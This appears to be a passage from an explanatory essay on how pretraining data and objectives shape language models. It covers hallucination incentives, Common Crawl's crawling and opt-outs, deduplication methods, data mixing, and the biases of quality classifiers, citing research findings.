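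These models had only 124 million weights, and simulated attackers could still provoke bad output from all of them. Google later used the idea in a larger model, PaLM 2. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that this work got good results on offensive text with markers on only a fraction of the data.

*Value-Based Pre-Training with Downstream Feedback* (Ke and Fanti, 2026) goes further and changes the prediction target itself. The "value" in its title means usefulness for a chosen task, in this case school mathematics, not moral value. The method adds a small second network that spreads the target at each position over several likely tokens, instead of using only the one that came next. This network learns to propose targets that would move the main model's weights in a direction close to the one that would improve its answers to 1,024 mathematics problems.

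The mathematics signal raised the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 56.5 to 59.0 percent on a mathematics test, with the same text and number of training steps. When Ke and Fanti replaced the signal with random numbers, the model scored 54.3 percent, so the improvement depended on the signal. A model with 7 billion weights gained less than one point, which is about the size of the measurement error. The smallest model improved at mathematics but fell from 38.1 to 35.0 percent on a broad test of knowledge. Because the training target no longer equals what people wrote, the proof that the best model copies the corpus no longer applies.

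In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) use a finished model to select what a new one should imitate. The procedure cuts a document into an opening and a continuation of 128 tokens. The model in training writes up to sixteen continuations, and in some versions another model rewrites the original. A judge model then scores the candidates, and training raises the probability of the best one relative to the worst. Early on, the judge mostly gives the top score to the original or rewritten text. Later it increasingly gives it to the new model's own continuations, so the model moves away from human writing and towards whatever the judge rewards.

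This raised the average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1 when training started from an existing base model with 1.4 billion weights. A separate run for factual accuracy raised the accuracy score from 42.3 to 57.6. The same model served as judge in training and as grader in much of the accuracy test, so some of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases. But scores also rose on multiple-choice questions that needed no grader, from 22.4 to 27.7 percent on one set.

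Optimising for safety did not optimise for accuracy, or the reverse, so developers who want both have to reward both. What gets rewarded also depends on how the instructions are worded. Under the safety instruction, the judge decides whether a text is safe without being given a definition of the word. The judge in the safety runs was trained on another model's verdicts, and only on cases where eight verdicts agreed, so it learned what counts as safe from cases that were clear to the earlier model. Under the accuracy instruction, the judge has to assume that the human continuation is accurate, which could lead it to accept a myth that the original author believed.

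The standard loss uses no ratings or judge, but it still rewards the model for predicting whatever text somebody wrote. Tan and colleagues object to this when the text is false or dangerous.

### Why base models guess

Language models often state false details with confidence. This fault, known as hallucination, is the clearest case of a disposition that comes partly from the objective. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that base models would hallucinate even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

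Suppose a date always follows the phrase "Her birthday is" in the corpus, because people rarely write it unless they know the date. If the phrase is about a woman whose birthday the corpus never mentions, the model can't work out the date, so its best prediction gives each of 365 dates an equal probability, for a loss of 5.90. If it gave "unknown" a probability of 0.9 and shared the rest equally among the dates, its loss would be 8.20. Training therefore pushes it towards naming a date. A date drawn from its predictions has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

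The general argument starts from the fact that some models never make errors. A model could always say "I don't know", or recite true sentences from its corpus. Both would be poor at matching the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does match it well has a minimum error rate, by linking writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. One can use a language model to sort them by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then:

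error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model writes something false. For birthdays the middle term is small, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and how often those statements occur in the corpus. If the two differ, scaling the probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so training tends to make δ small. That leaves the sorting error, which is large for facts that follow no pattern.

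If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts repeat it. They make errors on people whose birthday appears once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all.

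The formula treats all dates alike, so this isn't a bias towards particular content. But it does favour one behaviour, continuing as a knowledgeable writer would even where the model lacks the writer's knowledge. Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to any method of fitting a distribution of text from limited data, so predicting one token at a time isn't the cause. A model that matched an error-free distribution perfectly would make no errors.

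The argument also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which made an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for models to invent facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of books and articles, though models were notorious for inventing those too. Kalai and colleagues attribute some other errors to weak models. One model, for example, miscounted the letters in a word, while a reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and counted correctly.

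Post-training could remove much of the guessing, since the model no longer has to match the corpus and a model that admits ignorance is easy to describe. Kalai and colleagues say guessing persists because of how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains. They propose telling the model the penalty in advance. If it should answer only when it is more than 90 percent confident, it should lose nine points for a wrong answer, gain one point for a right answer, and score zero for "I don't know". Someone has to choose that threshold by deciding how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The pretraining loss contains no such threshold, because it scores "I don't know" only by how often people wrote it.

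## Collecting, deduplicating and mixing the text

Each extra copy of a text adds to its weight in the loss, so developers decide how much a text counts when they choose which pages to crawl, which copies to delete and how much of each source to use. Developers can't read billions of pages, so they make most of these choices with software and general rules.

### Which sites Common Crawl visits

Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit, supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and 76 percent of those for Olmo 3. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. The engineer said the archive covers a very small part of the web and that the common description of it as a copy of the internet is absolutely untrue.

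In August 2023 the organisation's database listed 25 billion web addresses, while a monthly crawl stopped at about three billion pages. Since 2017 Common Crawl has chosen among them mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links. If d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from site y to site x, the score of x is a sum over all other sites:

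H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

A site scores 600 if 100 other sites link directly to it and another 1,000 are two links away (100 + 500). A high score makes a site more likely to enter the crawl and raises the number of pages the crawler fetches there. Common Crawl then gives extra priority to pages that are new or that it hasn't fetched for a while.

Like the loss formula, this score doesn't depend on a site's content, but it does depend on how sites link to one another, and people who run websites create those links. Baack argues that communities with little presence on the web are less likely to be included. The staff use harmonic centrality because they find that it keeps out spam better than similar measures do. They also refuse on principle to remove pages for their content. The director pointed out that a researcher who wants to measure hate speech needs the hateful pages, and argued that anyone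 who wants to change a model's behaviour should do so later. The one exception is spam, where the engineer intervenes by hand to stop the crawler getting stuck in networks of junk pages.

Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a Common Crawl Foundation study, simulated how visiting sites in order of centrality affects a crawl. With a budget of 10 percent of the available pages, this roughly halved the number of top-level domains (such as .org or .de) compared with a random order. It also didn't reliably find more of the pages that developers want. Depending on the quality classifier, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as the random order did.

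Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each site, scoring them with a classifier, and crawling deeply only where the sample scores well. With a small crawl budget, this yielded up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per page fetched as crawling every site to the same depth. *Craw4LLM* (2025) introduced a version that takes more computation, in which a classifier scores every page the crawler fetches. Either method saves a lot of work for a developer who would discard low-scoring pages anyway. But Common Crawl serves many developers, and someone who disagrees with the classifier can't recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

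### What opt-outs remove

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl complies. European Union law lets companies copy web pages for training only if the rightholder has not opted out in a machine-readable form.

Few sites on the web as a whole opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because Lawenda's lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. A random sample from the Slovak domain registry gave 4.30 percent, compared with 2.94 percent for the Slovak sites from Common Crawl.

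Popular sites opt out more often than others. In Lawenda's data, sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that about a quarter of the world's thousand most visited sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with about a tenth of the top million.

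Whether news outlets block AI crawlers varies with their reputation and politics. Using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 3,668 outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 percent of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4 percent of those rated low. The figures were 58 percent for politically neutral outlets, 20 percent for left-leaning ones and 4 percent for right-leaning ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) similarly found that 60 percent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23 percent of reputable sites had done so.

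Both studies use ratings from the same website, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified sites without ratings, by whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans share links to them. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5 percent blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7 percent of those with a strongly one-sided audience. In September 2022, before most of these opt-outs, the two groups blocked Common Crawl at almost the same low rate.

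The effect on actual corpora is less clear. In FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, the share of tokens from sites with one-sided audiences rose from 27.7 percent in 2020 to 31.0 percent in 2025, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't infer that opt-outs caused the rise. They also checked whether the educational quality of the text had fallen and found that it had risen slightly. One reason may be that Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so a corpus that includes them still contains earlier pages from sites that now block the crawler. Those sites supplied more than a fifth of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb's educational subset. Opt-outs therefore probably matter most for how a model learns about recent events.

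Some opt-outs also reflect a hosting company's default rather than the site owner's decision. Lawenda traced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs to a single template from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops and preselects the opt-out for its customers. Preselected opt-outs appeared on 60 to 95 percent of a company's sites, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners had to turn them on themselves. Money also affects which crawlers a site admits. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking others, so a newspaper can be in one company's corpus and absent from another's.

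### Dates and licences

Olmo 3's training data has several cut-off dates. The web pages and academic PDFs run to December 2024, the mathematical web pages to September 2024, and the copy of Wikipedia only to March 2023. For an election in 2024, the model could therefore learn from news sites, blogs and forums, but not from an encyclopaedia article unless the web crawl had picked one up. The developers probably did not reuse an old copy of Wikipedia because of any view about elections, but the choice still determined whose accounts of the election the model learned from.

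Some developers also limit the corpus by copyright. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that after the Pile, an influential open corpus, went offline, it was replaced by the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. Selecting text by its legal status also changes its age and type. Old books are out of copyright, and scientists and encyclopaedia writers often choose open licences, while most novels, newspapers and recent political commentary remain protected. A model that uses such a corpus would probably be trained on more of the moral language of earlier periods and less current journalism. This is a guess, but it could be tested on the two models that the Common Pile's developers trained on the corpus.

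### When two texts count as the same

Ettinger and colleagues combined 104 Common Crawl releases for Olmo 3. About half of the URLs in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one, so the same page can enter the combined collection many times, especially if it belongs to a site with high centrality. Language detection and simple filters left 38.7 billion web documents, which deduplication reduced to 9.7 billion.

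Exact matching removed 67 percent of the documents. A hash function turns each document into a short code, identical documents get identical codes, and the software keeps one document per code. One extra comma changes the code, so the method catches only exact copies.

A method called MinHash finds near copies, such as the same article with a different header:

1. Software breaks each document into overlapping runs of, for example, five tokens.
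2. It applies many hash functions to the runs and keeps the smallest result from each function. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard index, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either.
3. It sorts the results into groups. Two documents are possible copies if they agree on every result in at least one group.
4. It compares the possible copies more carefully and keeps one document from each cluster.

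Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used 450 groups of 20 results. Two documents with a Jaccard index of s then become possible copies with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. To see what this means, suppose editors reprint a news story of 500 tokens and change some of them, spread evenly through the text:

| Tokens changed | Jaccard index | Chance that the software flags a copy |
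|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.82 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.66 | 12% |
| 30 | 0.54 | 0.2% |

If an editor changes one word in 25, the reprint will usually count as a separate text in training, even though any reader would recognise it as the same story. The method also produces false matches. Albalak and colleagues report that these are more common among long documents because the method ignores the order of the runs. One team therefore kept every near-duplicate longer than 6,000 characters.

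For Olmo 3, MinHash removed 23 percent of the documents left after exact matching. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster, which favours corrected versions of an article but may favour a site that reposted the article over the one that first published it.

Substring matching removes repeated passages instead of whole documents. The software joins the corpus into one string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows, which places repeated passages next to each other. Lee and colleagues removed repeats of at least 50 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues marked repeats of at least 500 bytes, kept at least one occurrence of each, and removed 14 percent of the remaining text. Most of the removed text is probably menus and legal notices, but a much-quoted paragraph from a speech would also qualify.

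Semantic deduplication looks for texts with the same meaning. A small model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups. Within each group, the software deletes documents whose embeddings are too similar to another's, as *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) used 1,000 groups for a corpus of manufacturing text, and this step and MinHash together removed about 80 percent of the documents.

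The choice of deduplication method affects how many statements of the same opinion stay in the data. If a hundred people independently write that a law is unfair, exact matching and MinHash will keep all hundred texts, because the wording differs. Semantic deduplication may keep only a few, because it treats texts with similar meanings as redundant. That is reasonable for product descriptions but questionable for political views.

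### What Lee and colleagues measured

Developers had practical reasons to adopt deduplication. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word advertisement for wedding designs more than 61,000 times in C4, an earlier filtered version of Common Crawl. They trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original C4, one on a version with near-copies removed, and one on a version with repeated substrings removed. They then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the corpus. After one pass through the training data, that share was 1.9 percent for the model trained on the original corpus and between 0.1 and 0.2 percent for the two trained on deduplicated versions. Those two models predicted other text about as well as the first, and sometimes better.

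Lee and colleagues summarised this as "significant advantages and no observed disadvantages". But they had measured only the amount of duplication, the quality of prediction and the copying, not the models' opinions or character. They say they didn't investigate negative consequences or the nature of the text that deduplication removes. They mention that it could harm performance on tasks that require memory, such as answering factual questions. They also mention that lines crediting an author often recur across documents, so removing repeated substrings could delete the credit and leave the content.

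The deduplicated models were worse at predicting new documents that had near copies in the original corpus, which could be a disadvantage, depending on what the model is for. Lee and colleagues regard this as less overfitting, which is fair if the copies are wedding advertisements. But if people copy a text because they value it, the result means that the model has learned less of what its society repeats.

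### What repetition means

Copies are hard to interpret because they have many causes. In C4, Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text was machine-generated, such as flight offers that differed only in the names of cities. In RealNews, a corpus of news articles, nearly 14 percent of the documents were near-duplicates, often because several sites had published the same agency story. Reprints are some evidence of a story's reach, and perhaps that several editors thought it worth printing, but they may also just reflect a contract with the agency. When the same page appears in twenty monthly crawls, the repetition reflects only the crawler's schedule.

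Removing perfect copies from repeated crawls is easy to defend. It is harder to decide what to do with prayers, laws, famous speeches and widely shared articles, because each copy may represent a separate decision to pass the text on. A developer who leaves the data alone is still making a choice, since keeping every copy treats publishing as a kind of vote, which spammers and large media groups can cast thousands of times. Keeping only one copy gives a text that thousands of people passed on the same weight as a text that nobody read.

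Ettinger and colleagues note that a high number of copies is a weak sign of good quality. They still removed duplicates from Olmo 3's training data, knowing that they would lose this information, and later repeated the documents that scored well with a quality classifier. Repetition in the final corpus therefore depends on the classifier's scores rather than on how many people copied a text.

A developer could compromise between keeping every copy of a text and keeping only one, for example by using the square root of the number of copies as its weight. The wire story with 400 copies in the strike example would then count 20 times. Another compromise, in *CuraWeb* (2026), softens semantic deduplication. Existing systems typically delete a document as soon as its similarity to another passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.95. CuraWeb's "soft deduplication" instead adds up penalties over many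 matches, so a single close match is not enough to remove a document. Among documents with similarities of 0.99 or more, this cut the share of supposed duplicates that were false positives from 37.5 to 28.0 percent. Softer methods reduce the damage from such errors, but someone still has to choose how fast a text's weight should grow as copies are added.

### Does deduplication change a model's leanings?

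A model predicts best when it matches the frequencies in its corpus, so removing three quarters of the documents as duplicates should change the model's output whenever the duplicates differ in content from the rest. Whether this measurably changes a disposition can be tested with Pythia, a suite of open models. Its developers trained each size of model twice, once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated version.

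*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) compared the two versions on gender bias. It used pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun and contained no words strongly linked to either gender. A model passed a pair if it assigned neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. On one set of short sentences, deduplication raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points for the models with 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, but lowered it by 17 points for the model with 410 million and by 12 points for the one with 12 billion.

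The largest model's existing preferences both grew after deduplication, for "she" on the short sentences and for "he" on sentences about occupations. These changes are large but follow no consistent pattern, and with one pair of models at each size they could be due to chance. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, cites a suggestion that even the order of the training data can affect such biases.

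No comparable test exists for political or moral leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counted about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in a sample of the deduplicated Pile, but we can't tell from that figure alone what deduplication changed. The claim that deduplication alters a model's values is an inference from the way the loss counts tokens, and no experiment has shown it.

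### How much of each source

After deduplication, developers decide how many tokens to take from each source. The table gives the main figures for Olmo 3, with the number of tokens available, the number in the final mix, and the ratio between them.

| Source | Available (billions) | In the mix (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.8 |
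| Computer code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers with formulas | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.7 |

A token on a mathematical web page counted about eight times as much, on average, as one on a general web page. Wikipedia, which many people would consider the most reliable of these sources, kept roughly its natural share, about 0.04 percent of the tokens. Developers at the same institute had given Wikipedia more weight in an earlier model, repeating it four times in one midtraining mix (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

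Developers often set such proportions by hand, and sometimes by convention. According to Baack, the BigScience project included Common Crawl in its corpus partly to make its model easier to compare with others. Automatic methods are now replacing these practices. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes two influential ones. DoReMi trains a small model and sets the proportions with a version of the worst-group method that Oren and colleagues used on restaurant reviews. Data Mixing Laws fits a formula that predicts a model's loss from the proportions of its sources.

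The method behind Olmo 3, described in *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), instead picks the mixture with the best predicted test results. The developers first divide the corpus into parts, such as code in one programming language or web pages on one of 24 topics. They then train tiny models, about five times as many as there are parts, on different random mixtures. For Olmo 3, each tiny model had 30 million weights and was trained on 3 billion tokens. The developers measure the probability each tiny model gives to the correct answers in a set of tests, and use these measurements to fit a statistical model that predicts the result for any mixture.

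In an experiment with models of one billion weights, the method improved average test performance by about 12 percent over using each source in its natural proportion, and the best mixture reached the same level in a third as many training steps. Other developers do much the same. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training about 60 small models in each round of experiments and tuning the mixture to a small set of benchmarks.

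The mixture therefore depends on the choice of tests. Chen and colleagues used 52, covering mathematics, coding and commonsense questions. They treated each subtest as a separate task and gave all tasks equal weight, so an ability with ten subtests influences the mixture ten times as much as an ability with one. Politics is one of the 24 topics, and the method raises or lowers the amount of political text according to how much it helps a tiny model with mathematics, code and common sense. This can happen without anyone holding a view about politics, and the procedure doesn't check whether the remaining political text is balanced.

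The supply of text also limits the mixture. Models learn little from seeing a document more than a few times, so Ettinger and colleagues avoided using any part of the corpus more than about four to seven times. Even at seven repetitions, Wikipedia would have made up only 0.4 percent of the corpus. A community that has written little therefore can't get a large share of the training text, even if developers want to give it one.

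A developer could add a test of political balance to the 52 and let the search take it into account. Someone would first have to define balance, and the test would have to give stable results on very small models. Ettinger and colleagues dropped several benchmarks because the scores were too noisy, including a yes-or-no benchmark on which models kept switching between the two answers. Political questionnaires would probably be too noisy as well, since even full-sized base models answer them incoherently.

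## Quality classifiers and text written by other models

Deduplication still leaves one copy of each spam page in the corpus, so developers also score pages with a quality classifier and drop those that score badly. A strict classifier can remove more than 90 percent of the text it scores, so a developer's definition of quality strongly affects the frequencies that the language model learns to match.

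### How a quality classifier works

Developers typically build and use one in five steps:

1. They choose a set of texts that count as good, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. They choose a contrast set, usually random web pages.
3. They train a small model to tell the two sets apart.
4. They score every page in the crawl with this model. A high score means that a page looks more like the good set than the contrast set.
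5. They set a cut-off, such as the top 10 percent of scores, and drop the pages below it.

The small model learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, so nobody has to write down what makes a text good. The difference it learns may be accuracy, topic, length or just a formal tone.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what such a score measures. Let g(x) be the probability of a page x in the good set and w(x) its probability in the contrast set. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier is as accurate as possible, the score is:

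s(x) = g(x) / [g(x) + w(x)]

Suppose travel guides make up 10 percent of both sets, while chemistry lessons make up 1 percent of the good set and 0.1 percent of the contrast set. A travel guide then scores 0.50 and a chemistry lesson 0.91, even though travel guides are ten times as common as chemistry lessons in the good set. To score well, a page must both resemble something in the good set and differ from most of the web.

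Filtered text can therefore be quite different from the good set. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on increasingly strict selections. Stricter selection generally made the models better at answering science questions, but for most good sets, the strictest selections made them worse at predicting the good set itself. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

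### Three definitions of "good"

OpenAI's 2020 filter for GPT-3 compared random Common Crawl pages with Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A linked page needed at least three upvotes, so Reddit's users helped to define quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that 71 percent of those users were male in 2016 and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI used the filter's scores to set each page's chance of staying in the corpus, so some low-scoring pages were kept.

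In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used about 200,000 good texts from two other sources: OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for fine-tuning chatbots, and the most popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the 10 percent of web pages with the highest scores.

FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024, relies on a language model's ratings instead of a set of good examples. Meta's Llama 3 rated web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned from 450,000 examples to predict those ratings, as *EngGPT2* (2026) describes. Under the instructions, a page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic and its third for being suitable for use in schools. The fourth requires a level "not higher than grade school", so a clear text on an advanced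 subject would probably get no more than three points.

Hugging Face kept pages with at least three points. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, whereas a cut-off of two would have left 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The small model can process at most 512 tokens at a time. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) describes scoring longer texts in chunks and averaging the results, so a long, chatty page may be rejected even if it contains one excellent passage. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) adapts the rating instructions for Hindi web pages and keeps the references to grade school.

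*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reproduces three real web pages with their FineWeb-Edu scores. One advertises a classroom activity on binary code, one reviews a chocolate and rose tea, and one is a blog post that invites readers to reply to a haiku. Only the FineWeb-Edu scores in the table are measured, and the other entries are guesses based on the texts that each filter counts as good.

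| Page | GPT-3's filter | DataComp-LM's filter | FineWeb-Edu's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary code activity | Probably a low score | Hard to predict | 4.17, kept |
| Tea review | Probably a low score | Probably dropped | 0.52, dropped |
| Haiku post | Probably a low score | Probably dropped | −0.04, dropped |

All three pages are short and informal, and none resembles an encyclopaedia article or a news report. The binary code page might do better with DataComp-LM's filter because it describes a task, but it explains very little. It only describes, for teachers, a worksheet that teaches binary code, and apparently this is enough for a high educational score. The tea review contains more usable information, including the amount of water and the steeping times, but none of it belongs in a school lesson.

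### Whose pages pass

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles published from 2010 to 2019 in 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers cover similar subjects across the country, and census data are available for the area around each school, so the researchers could compare articles from rich and poor areas within one kind of writing.

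The filter gives each article an estimated probability of being high quality. On average, this score was about one percentage point higher for each of the following differences, with the other factors held constant:

- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more of the area's adults having a college degree
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students at the school

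Each effect is small, but they add up. By these estimates, articles from a school in an entirely urban county would score about 12 points higher than those from a school in an entirely rural county, if homes in the urban county were worth four times as much and its share of graduates were 50 percentage points higher. But together the factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. The sample was limited to schools that used one website template, and the data describe neighbourhoods rather than the students who wrote the articles.

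Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and sports pieces 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality to test whether articles from richer areas score higher because they are better written. Scores for news articles from reliable and unreliable outlets did not differ significantly. Among 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to include personal experiences. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays generally scored lower than amateur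 fan fiction.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this work to the wider web in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location, and ran six quality filters and four English-detection filters on another page from each site. With a filter like GPT-3's, dropping the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages removed 33 percent of those by home inspectors and 24 percent of those by estate agents. Keeping only the top 10 percent retained 38 percent of pages by news correspondents.

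Nearly all the filters gave higher scores to individuals than to organisations, even within the same topic, partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Pages by people in prestigious occupations scored slightly higher, but a country's wealth had no significant relation to its scores. Topic affected the quality classifiers' scores more than who or where the author was. A filter can therefore disadvantage a group indirectly, by giving low scores to the topics its members write about.

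More recent filters also treat groups of writers differently. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. They ran 16 filters for quality, language and offensive content on web pages in this variety and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Text in this variety made up about 0.03 percent of documents in a sample of FineWeb, but only 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu.

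The exact shares are uncertain because Deas and colleagues used software to find the texts. When native speakers checked a sample from another corpus, they recognised features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts. Keeping more of the texts wouldn't guarantee a fair picture of the variety's speakers. Many of the texts were song lyrics or corporate marketing, and the native speakers considered over a quarter of those they assessed in the filtered corpus inappropriate for a model to generate.

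*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) applied its own quality classifier to more than 90 Common Crawl releases. Science, health and law scored well, as expected, but sensitive subjects such as war and protest had the third-highest share of high-quality pages. Most of these pages were news reports. A strict filter may therefore favour professional journalists' accounts of a protest over posts by the people who took part.

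These findings show which pages a filter keeps, but not whether a model trained on those pages leans differently from one trained on the rest. A difference in political leaning in particular is somewhat doubtful, because the open corpora researchers have compared lean in a similar direction despite their different filters.

### The case for filtering

Models trained on filtered text learn more per token. Li and colleagues compared filters by training otherwise identical models with 1.4 billion weights and scoring them on 22 tests, using a scale where random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. The score rose from 27.5 with only basic cleaning to 30.2 with their classifier. A model with 7 billion weights, trained mostly on the filtered text, answered 64 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Meta's slightly larger Llama 3 model scored 66 percent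 but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. Saving that much computation can make it possible for a university or small company to build a competitive model.

Strict filtering may leave too little text to train on, especially in languages other than English. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested this with about 500 million German web documents. They rated documents for coherence, information and educational value, and kept the 5 percent that passed on all three. They trained one model on 3.6 passes through this selection and another on the same number of tokens of random, unrepeated web text. With 350 million weights, the model trained on the selection averaged 39.2 percent across six tests, against 34.4 percent for the other. With 1 billion weights, its lead was slightly larger, at 5.1 points.

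The advantage remained after fine-tuning. After both larger models were trained on the same German instructions, other models judged 24 percent of answers correct for the filtered version and 18 percent for the random one. The larger model also kept improving when the researchers doubled the training to about seven passes over the selection.

Nearly half of the smaller model's gain came from the coherence filter alone, which removes truncated pages and meaningless strings of words. It raised the average from 34.4 to 36.5 percent, and it is hard to object to on grounds of bias. An unfiltered corpus isn't a fair sample of human opinion, since much of it is boilerplate and spam, and Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable.

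Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues offer further support in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025). They trained a classifier only on English examples of good and ordinary text, then used it to select pages in French, German and Chinese. Performance in those languages improved by 2 to 4 percent, so at least some of what the classifier learned applies beyond English.

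But filtering doesn't always help. In tests by Aynetdinov and colleagues, an existing German selection called AA High did slightly worse than random text, which they attribute to the weaker models used to rate it.

### Better at what?

In all these comparisons, a better model is one that scores higher on a particular set of tests. The German tests cover academic knowledge, school science, everyday situations and following the thread of a passage. Li and colleagues used 53 tests in all, with a similar emphasis plus some mathematics. A filter that selects pages suitable for schools should do well on such tests, and the German results suggest that this is part of the explanation:

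| Text the model trained on | Easy science questions | Last word of a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| Coherent | 42.7% | 38.3% |
| Educational | 50.9% | 36.5% |

Training on educational text greatly improved the model's answers to science questions. But the model predicted the last word of a passage better when it was trained on text that was merely coherent. Developers who care most about stories or conversation might therefore prefer a looser filter that only requires coherence.

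Nait Saada and colleagues took this logic further by using the science test itself as the set of good texts, which produced higher scores on that test than any other set they tried. They argue that classifier filtering is best understood as a way to fit a model to its evaluations.

Li and colleagues' own comparison of good sets is consistent with this. They trained models with 7 billion weights, used the same cut-off each time, and changed only the texts that counted as good:

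| Texts that count as good | Score on 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Instruction data and forum explanations | 41.0 |
| Approximation of GPT-3's mix | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

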